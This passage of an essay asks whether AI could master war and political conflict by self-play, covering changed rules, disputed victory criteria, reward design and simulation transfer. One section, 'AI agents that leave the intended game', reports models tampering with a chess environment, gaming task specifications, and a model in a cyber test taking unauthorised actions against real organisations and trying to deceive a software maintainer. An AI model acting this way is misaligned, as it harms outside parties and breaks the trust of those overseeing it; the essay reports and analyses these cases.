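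AlphaZero's method also works well under new rules, provided that it can be retrained. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained it from scratch on nine variants of chess. One banned castling, another let players capture their own pieces, and a third allowed pawns to move only one square at a time. In the third, Black can safely put a knight on a square where, in ordinary chess, a two-square pawn move would attack both black knights at once. A program trained on ordinary chess might avoid a good move because of a threat that no longer exists. Tomašev and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero can play the equivalent of decades of human games within a day. They had no rival programs to measure its strength in the variants, so the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik assessed its play.

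A single program can also learn several sets of rules. The Go program KataGo trained under randomly chosen rules, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), and its network receives the current rules as part of its input. This prepares it only for rule variations its designer thought of. One attacking program in that paper tricked KataGo into ending the game when the scoring rules gave the attacker the win, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

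Much smaller changes can ruin the performance of a program that has practised only one version of a game. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks and break them. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a standard learning program on the ordinary game, then tested it on variations without further practice. They compared it with their own program, which learned cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball touches a brick.

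| Change to the game | Standard program, images only | Standard program, told where objects are | Program that learned cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks reappear in random places | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The program that had learned cause and effect scored 36.3 in the ordinary game, so raising the paddle didn't lower its score. Kansky and colleagues don't give the standard program's score in the ordinary game, and that program had little training. But *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports that a program of the same type scored over 400 in normal Breakout and at most 3 in altered versions. Newer programs have the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning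 Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes large drops in performance on easier versions of Atari games.

These programs had learned which button to press when the screen looked a certain way, but not why pressing it worked. An AI commander with that kind of skill might fail if the enemy changed something trivial. The other program's scores suggest that this weakness depends on what a system learns and isn't inherent to machine learning.

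Language models contain much more knowledge about the world than a Breakout program, but they have also performed poorly when rules change. In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the rules are written on blocks that the player can push around. *Baba Is AI* (2024), which turned the game into a test for AI, describes a level where the player has to break up the sentence "wall is stop" to get through a wall, then build "door is win" and walk to the door. *Baba is LLM* (2025) found that such puzzles remained difficult for reasoning models. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that even under the standard rules, language models made worse moves, and more illegal ones, as positions became less like those in normal games. Extra reasoning helped least in the most unusual positions. Far stronger models have been released since these tests.

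### AI agents that leave the intended game

The evidence so far suggests that AI is vulnerable when somebody else changes the rules, but AI agents also sometimes depart from the intended rules themselves. In early 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against a much stronger program. Some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, often tampered with the computer environment running the game instead of trying to play better, though nobody had suggested it. Older models tampered only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

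This behaviour also occurs outside chess. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tasks in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording a sale that didn't count. Every leading model they tested exploited such flaws in most of the tasks. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after training to reason, and found that the rate of exploitation rose by 32% to 170%. That training relied heavily on maths and coding problems with answers that a program could check. Telling a model not to use a particular flaw reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

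In a more serious case, in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reported in October that no real-world harm had resulted.

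In effect, the model added players who had never agreed to take part. It isn't clear that it understood this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the test in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

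These cases count against the idea that a machine trained under fixed rules will stay within the rules people had in mind. The chess models found actions that the computer allowed but the designers hadn't intended, much as the Germans attacked through the Ardennes. But the models were acting inside computer systems, where an agent can try something and see at once whether it works, and nobody has to agree to the change. A politician who wants to add an option or change the order of votes needs other people to accept it, and none of these experiments tested whether a machine could get people to agree.

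### Who benefits from open rules?

In Riker's account, the losers had the strongest reason to look for a new issue, since the existing ones were working against them. If that holds generally, rules that players can change make every lead less secure, including an AI's. People losing to a machine at trading, for example, could cancel its trades, close its accounts or make its business illegal. The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 changed the rules against Van Riper in a similar way.

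However, a player needs the power to change the rules as well as a reason. People currently control the courts, parliaments, exchanges and power stations. This gives them an advantage in resources and authority, much like the one Hoel gives humanity in Conquer the World. They would lose part of that advantage wherever they let AI make the decisions.

If the new rules can be written as a program, the AI has the advantage because it learns faster. AlphaZero took hours to master a version of chess that people would have taken years to explore. If the rules can't be written that way, the advantage goes to whoever understands the situation well enough to manage without practice. People were much better at this than the Breakout programs, but that is weak evidence about a general-purpose AI more capable than any person.

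A player can also gain an advantage by thinking of a move that its opponent hasn't considered, such as scissors when the opponent knows only rock and paper. A more intelligent AI would probably find moves that its opponents had missed, but people might surprise it with moves absent from its training. Whoever acts first can also gain a great deal before anyone settles whether the move was allowed. The London Metal Exchange cancelled the nickel trades within hours, and the courts took more than two years to confirm that it had the right to do so.

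## Who decides what counts as winning a war or a political contest?

A program that learns by self-play needs a reward for every finished episode, and similar results must earn similar rewards. Even in Go, DeepMind had to choose its scoring rules carefully to meet these requirements. To train a program on wars, someone would have to decide when each war ended, which results to count and whose interests the rewards should reflect.

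In *Theory of Victory*, the military historian Bartholomees (2008) argues that victory in war is an assessment, not a fact. Commanders can usually tell who won a battle from the ground taken, the prisoners and the casualties. Who won the whole war depends on how people judge the political situation afterwards, and they can reasonably disagree. Bartholomees grades success in seven steps from defeat to victory, with "not win", a tie and "not lose" in the middle, and separately rates how far the war settled the underlying dispute. Each side gets its own grade, so one side can win without the other losing, unlike in chess.

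### Results that don't last

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general, wrote in *On War* (1832) that war is a continuation of policy by other means. On this view, winning battles is useful only if it serves a political purpose. He also warned that the result of a war is never final, because the defeated state may see it as a temporary misfortune that politics can later put right. A program that scored wars on the day the fighting stopped would give France +1 for 1918, although Germany invaded again in 1940 and made France sign an armistice.

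The loser also has some say in whether it has lost. For Clausewitz, victory required the enemy to lose more material strength than the victor, lose morale, and openly admit this by giving up its intentions. In September 1870, the Prussians captured the French emperor, Napoleon III, and his army at Sedan. Strachan (2026) points out in *How Do Wars End?* that this didn't end the war, because the French fought on without him.

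Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later served in Ronald Reagan's Defense Department, thought governments often plan the start of a war in detail but barely plan its end. Bryen (2019), in *There is No New Thing Under the Sun*, retells an example from Iklé's book *Every War Must End*. Before attacking Pearl Harbor in 1941, Japanese planners carefully counted their equipment, fuel and men. But the navy's chief of staff told the emperor that even a decisive naval victory would not end the war, because Japan had no way to make the Americans give up. These planners could not have told a programmer clearly which final positions to score as wins.

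Iklé also saw that a country's interests can differ from its leader's. Peace may require the leader's removal, and he can't ask his ministers to debate that frankly.

### Scoring one war nine ways

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had captured land from both in 1967. The Egyptians crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai desert and drove the Israelis back. Later that month the Israelis crossed the canal in the other direction and surrounded one of Egypt's armies, before the United States and the Soviet Union pressed both sides into a ceasefire. The table compares the results for Egypt and Israel.

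| What the score measures | Better result for |
|---|---|
| Land gained, when the fighting stopped | Israel |
| Land gained, ten years later | Egypt |
| Number of soldiers killed | Israel |
| Soldiers killed as a share of the population | Egypt |
| Stated aims, when the fighting stopped | Neither |
| Stated aims, ten years later | Egypt, in part |
| Leader still in office after one year | Egypt |
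| Leader still in office after ten years | Neither |
| Leader's political camp still in power after ten years | Egypt |

Israel ended the fighting with more new land than it had lost, but by 1982 it had returned almost all of Sinai under a peace treaty. The Israeli security group IDSF, which argues that Israel clearly won, counts nearly 2,700 dead on the Israeli side and 20,000 on the other. But Israel had about 3.3 million people and Egypt had about 35 million, so even if all 20,000 had been Egyptians, Egypt would have lost 57 people in every 100,000, compared with about 82 for Israel.

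The Cairo Review's *1973—A Global Paradigm Shift* argues that aims matter more than tangible gains, because governments use force to achieve political objectives. Shoufani's *Israeli Reactions to the War* reports that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, said he wanted Israel to withdraw from all the land it had captured in 1967. Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, said that Israel had no political aims and wanted to defeat the attackers, deprive them of any gains and inflict heavy losses. When the fighting stopped, Israel still held most of Sinai, but Egyptian troops were dug in on the Israeli side of the canal. Ten years later Egypt had Sinai back, though Israel kept the other territories.

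However, 84% of Israelis polled just after the war believed that the Arabs had been trying to destroy Israel. If that was the aim, Egypt failed completely. Scoring a war by its aims requires finding out what they were, and governments often have reasons to hide or exaggerate them.

Israelis blamed their leaders for the losses. According to Project Syndicate's *Did Hezbollah Win?*, Prime Minister Golda Meir, Dayan, and the heads of the army and military intelligence soon lost their posts. Sadat stayed in office until 1981, when Islamist soldiers assassinated him at a parade celebrating the war, and his vice-president succeeded him. Meir's Labor Party, by contrast, lost power in 1977. It returned to government in a coalition in 1984, so scoring the war after eleven years would give a different result again.

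The choice of measure would change what an AI learned. An AI in Sadat's place that was rewarded for land held when the fighting stopped would learn not to attack. If it was rewarded for land held ten years later, it might learn to attack even if it expected to do badly on the battlefield. But over ten years other events also affect the score. Sadat flew to Jerusalem in 1977 to offer peace, and Jimmy Carter helped negotiate the treaty, so nobody can say how much the war contributed to Egypt's recovery of Sinai. Israel also gained from the treaty, which brought peace with its strongest neighbour. The contest was therefore not zero-sum, and the minimax guarantee that makes self-play safe in chess would not apply.

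### Keeping score and fixing the match

In *Failing to Win*, the political scientists Johnson and Tierney describe two ways people judge wars and crises. In *scorekeeping*, people compare each side's material gains and losses. In *match-fixing*, their existing beliefs, a few symbolic events, and the efforts of politicians and journalists distort their judgment.

In May 1975, 41 American servicemen died in a botched attempt to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized. Americans regarded the operation as a triumph. Between 1992 and 1994, 43 Americans died in Somalia during an intervention that saved more than 100,000 lives, according to Johnson and Tierney's article *The Wars of Perception*. In October 1993, after the public had seen pictures of Somalis mistreating dead American soldiers, 25% of Americans called the intervention a success and 66% called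 it a failure.

In the Tet Offensive of early 1968, communist forces attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam. Johnson and Tierney write in the same article that as many as half of the 80,000 attackers died in the first month, and that the Viet Cong, the South Vietnamese insurgents, failed to hold a single target. But President Lyndon Johnson had spent the previous months telling Americans that victory was close. Approval of his handling of the war fell to 26%. Before Tet, 58% of Americans called themselves hawks and 26% doves. Two months later, doves slightly outnumbered hawks.

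Even people who set out to measure the results of the Tet Offensive can disagree about them. The historian Edwin Moise (2017) argues that many writers exaggerate the losses of the Viet Cong, who remained a fighting force. The count of communist deaths comes near 40,000 only if it runs until late February, by which time more than 2,000 Americans had died too. Moise also disputes the claim that Tet made the United States give up, since President Johnson responded by using more troops and air power.

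I also doubt that Americans' loss of confidence after Tet was just an error of perception. If Clausewitz was right that morale is part of victory, that loss was one of the offensive's real effects. Bartholomees repeats a story in which Harry Summers, an American colonel, told a North Vietnamese officer after the war that the United States had won all the battles, and the officer replied that this might be true but was also irrelevant.

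Israelis' memories of the 1973 war are just as hard to explain by gains and losses. Liebman (1993), in *The Myth of Defeat*, asks why they recall it as a calamity. They don't remember the wars of 1948 and 1956 with the same gloom, although more than 6,000 Israelis died in the first, when the population was a fifth of its 1973 size, and Israel had to give back all the land it captured in the second. In IDSF's survey for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1973 war, 62% of Israelis said that Israel had won and 22% said it hadn't, but only 19% called the result a clear victory. Among people who had been over 16 at the time, 34% called it a clear victory, compared with 18% of those born later.

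Quandt (2023) writes that most Egyptians considered the 1973 war a success, and that Sadat had no interest in revealing how close he had come to defeat. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, so Americans who judged the settlement in 1962 left out one of the main Soviet gains. *Essence of Victory* found that people used few objective criteria to decide who had won that crisis.

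### Aims that change during a war

Britain entered the First World War after Germany invaded Belgium. In September 1914 it agreed with France and Russia that none of them would make peace separately. Strachan explains that this agreement expanded the allies' aims, and by March 1915 Britain had accepted that Russia could take Istanbul if they won. Iklé thought that fighting makes compromise harder, because people want the settlement to justify the sacrifices they have made.

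Aims can also shrink. In 2011 a British minister, asked about the strategy in Afghanistan, began his answer with helping Afghans to stabilise their country and ended with choosing a suitable date to leave. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 to keep it. Bartholomees writes that once a coalition had formed against Saddam, his aim became the survival of his regime, which allowed him to claim victory after a crushing battlefield defeat.

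Changing aims make it hard to design a reward. If the reward followed a program's current aims, the program could raise its score by giving up the difficult ones, as Saddam did. But if the reward stayed tied to the original aims, the program might keep fighting for something its government no longer wanted.

### Body counts

Because the real result of a war comes late and people dispute it, commanders look for something they can measure every day. By 1967 the US Army in Vietnam was producing 14,000 pounds of reports a day, more than anyone could absorb. Strachan says the number of enemy dead became the most obvious measure by default, and that political pressure encouraged headquarters to inflate it. His main complaint is that even an accurate and rising body count might not have shown that the Americans were winning.

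Suppose that bombing villages kills 1,000 enemy fighters a month but drives 1,200 people to join them, while guarding the villages kills 300 and drives 100 to join. A program rewarded for the body count would choose bombing, and the enemy would grow by 200 a month instead of shrinking by 200. The program could also earn more reward by prolonging the war, since peace would end the killing it is rewarded for.

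People can at least notice when such a measure has become absurd. In 1916 *The Wipers Times*, a newspaper written by British soldiers in the trenches, mocked official estimates of German losses with a calculation that left only 16 Germans on the Western Front.

Stand-in measures can be useful when someone can check them against the real result. OpenAI's engineers could see from thousands of finished Dota games whether the points for gold and kills were helping their program win. The Vietnam War was fought only once, so nobody can check in the same way whether high body counts lead to victory.

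### Does a player need an agreed score?

An AI in a conflict would only need a goal of its own and some way to tell whether it was getting closer, not agreement among historians that it had won. Rao, in *How to Not Lose at 4d Chess*, quotes Henry Kissinger's observation that a conventional army loses if it does not win, while guerrillas win if they do not lose. The two sides define winning differently and can still fight each other. An AI might have a clearer goal than a government, which has to satisfy ministers, soldiers and voters who want different things.

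Disagreement about what counts as victory therefore doesn't protect people from a hostile machine. But having a clear goal doesn't give the machine practice at reaching it. Sadat knew that he wanted Sinai back, but he couldn't fight one war after another to the end to test ways of getting it.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that nearly any ambitious agent would have reason to survive and acquire resources. A developer could define a consistent reward from these goals, since a computer can count money, energy or chips without human judgement. However, survival would be a poor reward for learning about conflict between states, because conquerors have very rarely wiped out a recognised state since 1945. If 99% of states survive a crisis whatever they do, the result carries on average only about a twelfth as much information as the result of a contest with even odds. Resources are more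 informative but can mislead in the same way as a body count. For example, in October 1973 the Israeli military journalist Zeev Shiff considered the land Israel had just captured a burden on its army.

Another option is a *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict how people would judge a result. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used one to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, without writing a formula for a good backflip. A simple version gives each result a score, r, such that the share of people who call it a success is

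1 / (1 + e^(−r))

If we exclude people without an opinion, the American poll on Somalia gives r = ln(25/66) ≈ −0.97, and the Israeli poll on the 1973 war gives r = ln(62/22) ≈ 1.04. A program trained on these scores would rank a war that killed nearly 2,700 Israeli soldiers above a mission that lost 43 American soldiers and saved more than 100,000 lives.

Better-informed judges and more careful questions would improve a reward model. The model can also apply the same standard to every episode, so people could define a reward for war. But the model learns the judges' biases along with their values, and a program could earn a high score by making a bad result look good. In war this isn't always cheating, since convincing the enemy that they have lost is part of winning.

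Some results leave little to argue about. In 146 BC the Romans destroyed Carthage, annexed its territory and killed or enslaved its people. Elections have official winners. In 2016 Hillary Clinton received more votes than Donald Trump, but Trump became president because electoral votes decide the presidency. An election settles only who takes office, though, and winning one can make a politician lose the next, as may have happened to Stephen Douglas.

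The debate about superintelligence is mostly about conquest and extinction, where the result would be clear, as it was when Rome destroyed Carthage. An AI that controlled every government would have won by almost any measure, so ambiguous rewards are a poor reason to doubt that an AI could conquer the world. They are a better reason to doubt that it could learn how by practice alone, because a value function has to estimate who is ahead along the way, even when the final result is clear. Napoleon may have seemed to be winning when he entered Moscow in September 1812 and waited for the tsar to ask for peace, but by December he had lost most of his army.

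## Which parts of a conflict can be simulated well or scored automatically?

During Napoleon's invasion of Russia, people could check whether a bridge had held or a supply wagon had arrived, even when nobody could be sure whether he was winning. One reply to the objection, similar to one Barak and Edelman received, is that an AI needn't master conflict as a whole if it can win the parts that resemble games. The table ranks some of these parts from most to least game-like.

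| Part of a conflict | What an AI can practise on | What gives the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The problem itself | A proof checker |
| Computer security | A copy of the software or network | A program, in most tests |
| Flying and driving | A simulator with small errors | A clock or a count of hits |
| Supply | A model of roads, fuel and stocks | Deliveries, within days |
| Weapons design | A physics simulator, corrected by tests | Test results, then combat |
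| Persuasion | Real people, or poor imitations of them | Surveys and votes |
| Choosing aims and allies | Past cases and wargames | People, who disagree |

### Learning from exact verdicts

A *verifiable reward* is a training score that a program can compute by checking the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train a language model. The model writes several attempts at each problem. For a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code on test cases. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and DeepSeek also rewarded the model for using the required format.

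The training method then compares the attempts with one another. If attempt i earned the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the words of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on the change in each round. The group average takes the place of a separate value function.

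If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens 92% of the time with a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, but only 17% of the time with one it solves once in five. The model therefore needs problems near the limit of its ability. Self-play provides the right difficulty automatically, because the program plays an equally strong copy of itself, but here somebody has to find suitable problems.

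DeepSeek trained one version of its model, R1-Zero, with these rewards alone. Its score on a competition for strong American school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it also learned to spend longer on problems by re-examining its first approach. But nothing rewarded it for being readable, and it mixed languages in its answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the mixing to optimising only the rule-based reward.

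Some of the improvement may come from ability the model already had. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of these methods, cites a finding that random or even incorrect rewards worked as well as correct ones for some models. Many tasks also have no rule for checking the answer. Creative writing is one, and a war plan is more like creative writing than like a task with a checkable answer. DeepSeek's earlier model V3 needed a learned reward model for creative writing, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek avoided such reward models when it trained R1-Zero to reason, because it had seen models learn to exploit them.

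Checking only the final answer can also reward a correct guess. A proof checker such as Lean is stricter because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth external force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

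In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture is about how hard it is even to approximate the best solution to many problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. According to Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026), an AI disproof of that conjecture, which is about the shapes behind many optimisation problems, passed Lean's check in November.

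These proofs extend AI's success well beyond Go. Mathematics has no list of legal moves to choose from and no equal opponent to practise against, and nobody had a correct answer for the AI to copy. The models were also trained on a great deal of human mathematics, so exact checking doesn't fully explain their success. A proof checker also can't test whether a theorem describes the world. The Navier–Stokes proof is about an ideal fluid, so an aircraft designer would still need wind-tunnel tests.

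Scores in computer security are almost as clear. In a typical evaluation, an AI has to retrieve a piece of data from a test network, and a program checks the answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level security tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

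However, test networks usually have no defenders who notice an intruder and respond. The score also covers only the break-in. A program can't compute whether a government whose network has failed will give in, retaliate or ask an ally for help.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

Physical skills are harder to practise in a simulator, because no program reproduces exactly how air moves or what a camera records. *Sim-to-real transfer* means using a skill learned in simulation in the physical world. Drone racing tests this well because pilots fly through a series of gates against the clock, and a crash risks only a small drone.

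*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone-racing system that first trained for 100 million steps in a simulator, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. Its reward rose as it approached the next gate, kept the gate in view and flew smoothly, and fell if it crashed.

The team then flew the real drone around the track three times over, for about 50 seconds in all, while cameras in the hall recorded its true position. They found two kinds of error in the simulator. The drone's movements differed from the predictions in ways that mostly repeated themselves, so the team corrected each predicted acceleration, a, using the errors, e, from the five most similar moments in the recordings:

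a(corrected) = a(simulated) + (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅) / 5

The errors in the drone's estimates of its own position were more random, so the team fitted a statistical model that could generate new errors of the same kind. Swift then practised for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time by half a second. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, while an expert takes about 220, though the pilots' cameras sent four times as many images per second. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision, and the other two came from flying too slowly. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

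Another way to cope with an inexact simulator is to vary its settings at random, which is called *domain randomisation*. This is much like training an AI in combat simulations with different laws of attrition. Suppose the fastest line through a gate works only if the motors deliver at least 95% of their expected thrust. A program that always practises at 100% will take that line every time. If the thrust in each practice flight is instead drawn at random between 70% and 130%, the line fails in 42% of flights, and the program learns to leave more room, though this makes it somewhat slower.

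Kaufmann and colleagues tested a randomised policy in a more realistic simulation, and it couldn't finish a lap. But Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues in Delft later succeeded with much heavier randomisation, varying many of the simulator's settings by 40% or 50% (*MonoRace*, 2026). They also used real flights to correct for the angle of the camera, which shifted after crashes. In April 2025 their drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, although neither drone recorded a time in the final.

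The Delft simulator predicted real completion times well but was much worse at predicting crashes, because it didn't reproduce the drone's mistakes in interpreting its camera images. A military planner could have the same problem with a simulator that accurately predicts how long a successful attack will take, but not how often attacks will fail.

### More drones on the track

The behavior of other racers is harder to simulate than airflow. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) found that when four copies of a policy trained alone raced one another in simulation, they collided at the first gate 85% of the time. Policies trained together avoided each other almost perfectly, but when each raced against copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the course on average. The Diplomacy program DORA similarly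 learned habits that suited only its training partners.

Geles and colleagues got better results by training against a varied group of opponents, including reckless ones, and by simulating the wind from nearby drones. They then raced three of their drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The drones completed 92% of the course on average and Schaepper 58%, although both always finished when flying alone. Schaepper said falling behind early forces a pilot to take more risks. Cameras around the hall gave the AI drones every drone's exact position, which they would not have for an enemy's drones in a real conflict. In simulated races with eight drones, they completed only 56% of the course.

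Conditions were less helpful to the AI in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat the best AI drone 5–4. Unlike the AI, Kim could recover from a knock. Changes in lighting also affected the AI's camera. In a separate race between four AI drones, only one finished. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said the team trains with disturbances but sometimes "you only discover the problems after the flight".

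### Racing cars and fighter jets

The difference between a game and reality is easy to see in motor racing. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a program that drove faster than the best of more than 50,000 human players of a realistic racing game. Its successor, Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy, also had to race against opponents. It lost a team match to top players 86–70 in July 2021 and won the rematch 104–52 in October.

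Sophy trained in Gran Turismo itself, so its simulator was exact, but its reward was hard to get right. Winning by ramming other cars breaks the rules of the sport, and those rules leave some cases to judgement. Machine learning experts and game designers refined the reward over time, according to *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025). If scoring sportsmanship on a racetrack takes this much work, scoring proportionate use of force would take far more.

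Real driverless cars are still slower than the best human drivers. At a 2025 event in Abu Dhabi, the former Formula 1 driver Daniil Kvyat's best lap took 57.57 seconds, compared with 59.1 for the Technical University of Munich's car (*Triumph in Abu Dhabi*). The Munich car won the driverless race after the leader hit a very slow car that didn't react to the others. Five driverless cars raced at Imola in Italy in September 2026, according to NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world’s first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026). That month, Maher (2026) wrote in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* that such cars were a few seconds slower than human drivers.

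Air combat is the closest of these skills to war. In August 2020, a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The contest, AlphaDogfight, was part of a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The aircraft had only guns, and the program knew exactly where its opponent was. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, told Fortune (2020) that pilots never trust simulation alone.

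DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how AI programs flew a real fighter, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, in December 2022. In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots on board never had to take over.

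These flights are good evidence that the skill transfers to a real aircraft, but not that the AI flies better than people, because officials refused to tell Defense News (2024) how often it had won. A dogfight is also a small part of an air war, and somebody still has to decide where to send the aircraft and whether to shoot.

### Supply, weapons and persuasion

Supply is easier to simulate when no enemy interferes with it. A computer can calculate how much fuel a convoy needs, and within days everyone knows whether the convoy arrived. In early 2022, breakdowns, shortages and Ukrainian attacks stalled a Russian column roughly 40 miles long on its way to Kyiv. A good model could have predicted the fuel shortages more easily than the ambushes.

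Weapons designers have excellent simulators for some purposes. The United States ended explosive nuclear tests in 1992 and has since relied on computer models and smaller experiments to judge whether its warheads still work. For these models, designers can draw on data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. They have no such data for a new kind of weapon. The American navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo it had barely tested with live warheads. It ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy did not fix it until late 1943. An AI that had optimised the design against the navy's peacetime tests would have kept the same faults.

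Persuasion has a usable score but no good simulator. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people and measured how much the people's opinions changed. Training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, because the score measured only changes in opinion.

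Even an experiment that large offers far less practice than self-play. An AI could practise on simulated people instead, but it would then learn what persuades the simulations, which may not persuade real people. The Diplomacy study shows how misleading this could be, because some models in it gave way to a fake administrator's commands. Moving someone a few points on a survey is also much easier than getting a general to change sides.

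### Does winning the parts win the war?

At Königgrätz in 1866, Prussian soldiers could fire several times as fast as the Austrians, and could reload lying down. Prussia won the battle and, within weeks, the war. In 1870 the French had a rifle with about twice the range of the Prussian one, but they lost to the Prussians, who had better artillery and got their troops to the front faster. A lead in one measurable part of a conflict can decide a war, but the other side may lead in a different part.

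The main question is whether success in one part of a conflict can make up for failure in another. Suppose a campaign needs four things to go right: supply, intelligence, fighting and the support of an ally. If each has an independent 80% chance, the campaign succeeds 41% of the time. An AI that raised the first three to 99% would bring this to 78%. But if the ally had only a 20% chance of staying loyal, the campaign would succeed just 19% of the time, even with the AI. If the fighting could end before the ally's decision mattered, that limit would disappear, and a large enough lead in one part could be enough to win.

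Codebreaking is about as easy to score as any part of war, because a wrongly decoded message is usually nonsense. British codebreakers read many German submarine messages in 1941, which helped convoys avoid attack. In February 1942 the submarines in the Atlantic switched to a more complicated version of their cipher machine, and the British could read hardly any of those messages until December. The switch removed the British advantage even though the Germans hadn't realised their old cipher was broken, and a faster codebreaker might have regained that advantage in days.

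A technical success can also affect which side a country joins. In January 1917 the British decoded a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Its publication helped bring the Americans into the war on Britain's side. A machine could score the decoding, but not the British decisions about when to show the Americans the telegram and how to do so without revealing that they were reading other countries' messages.

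Even an enormous technical lead may not prevent a challenge. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin in June 1948. The Americans and British supplied the city by air for almost a year, and the Soviets lifted the blockade. The airlift worked only because the Soviets chose not to shoot down the planes, a choice nobody could have predicted from how much cargo the planes could carry.

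Barak and Edelman argue that an AI would also have to beat people who had their own AI. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws the organisers planted in software and repaired 43 of them. Defenders can therefore use the same kind of training as attackers. The argument that an AI could win a conflict by winning parts of it is strongest if one AI is far ahead of every other system in a part that matters, and can use that lead before anyone catches up.

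## How well do general-purpose AI models handle strategy without a simulator?

An AI that could break codes, fly fighters and plan deliveries would still have to decide whom to fight, when to stop and what to offer an ally. These decisions are hard to learn well in any simulator, but people learn them in other ways, such as by reading history. Shortly before the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how Europe blundered into war in 1914. During the crisis he told his brother he didn't want anyone to write a comparable book about October 1962.

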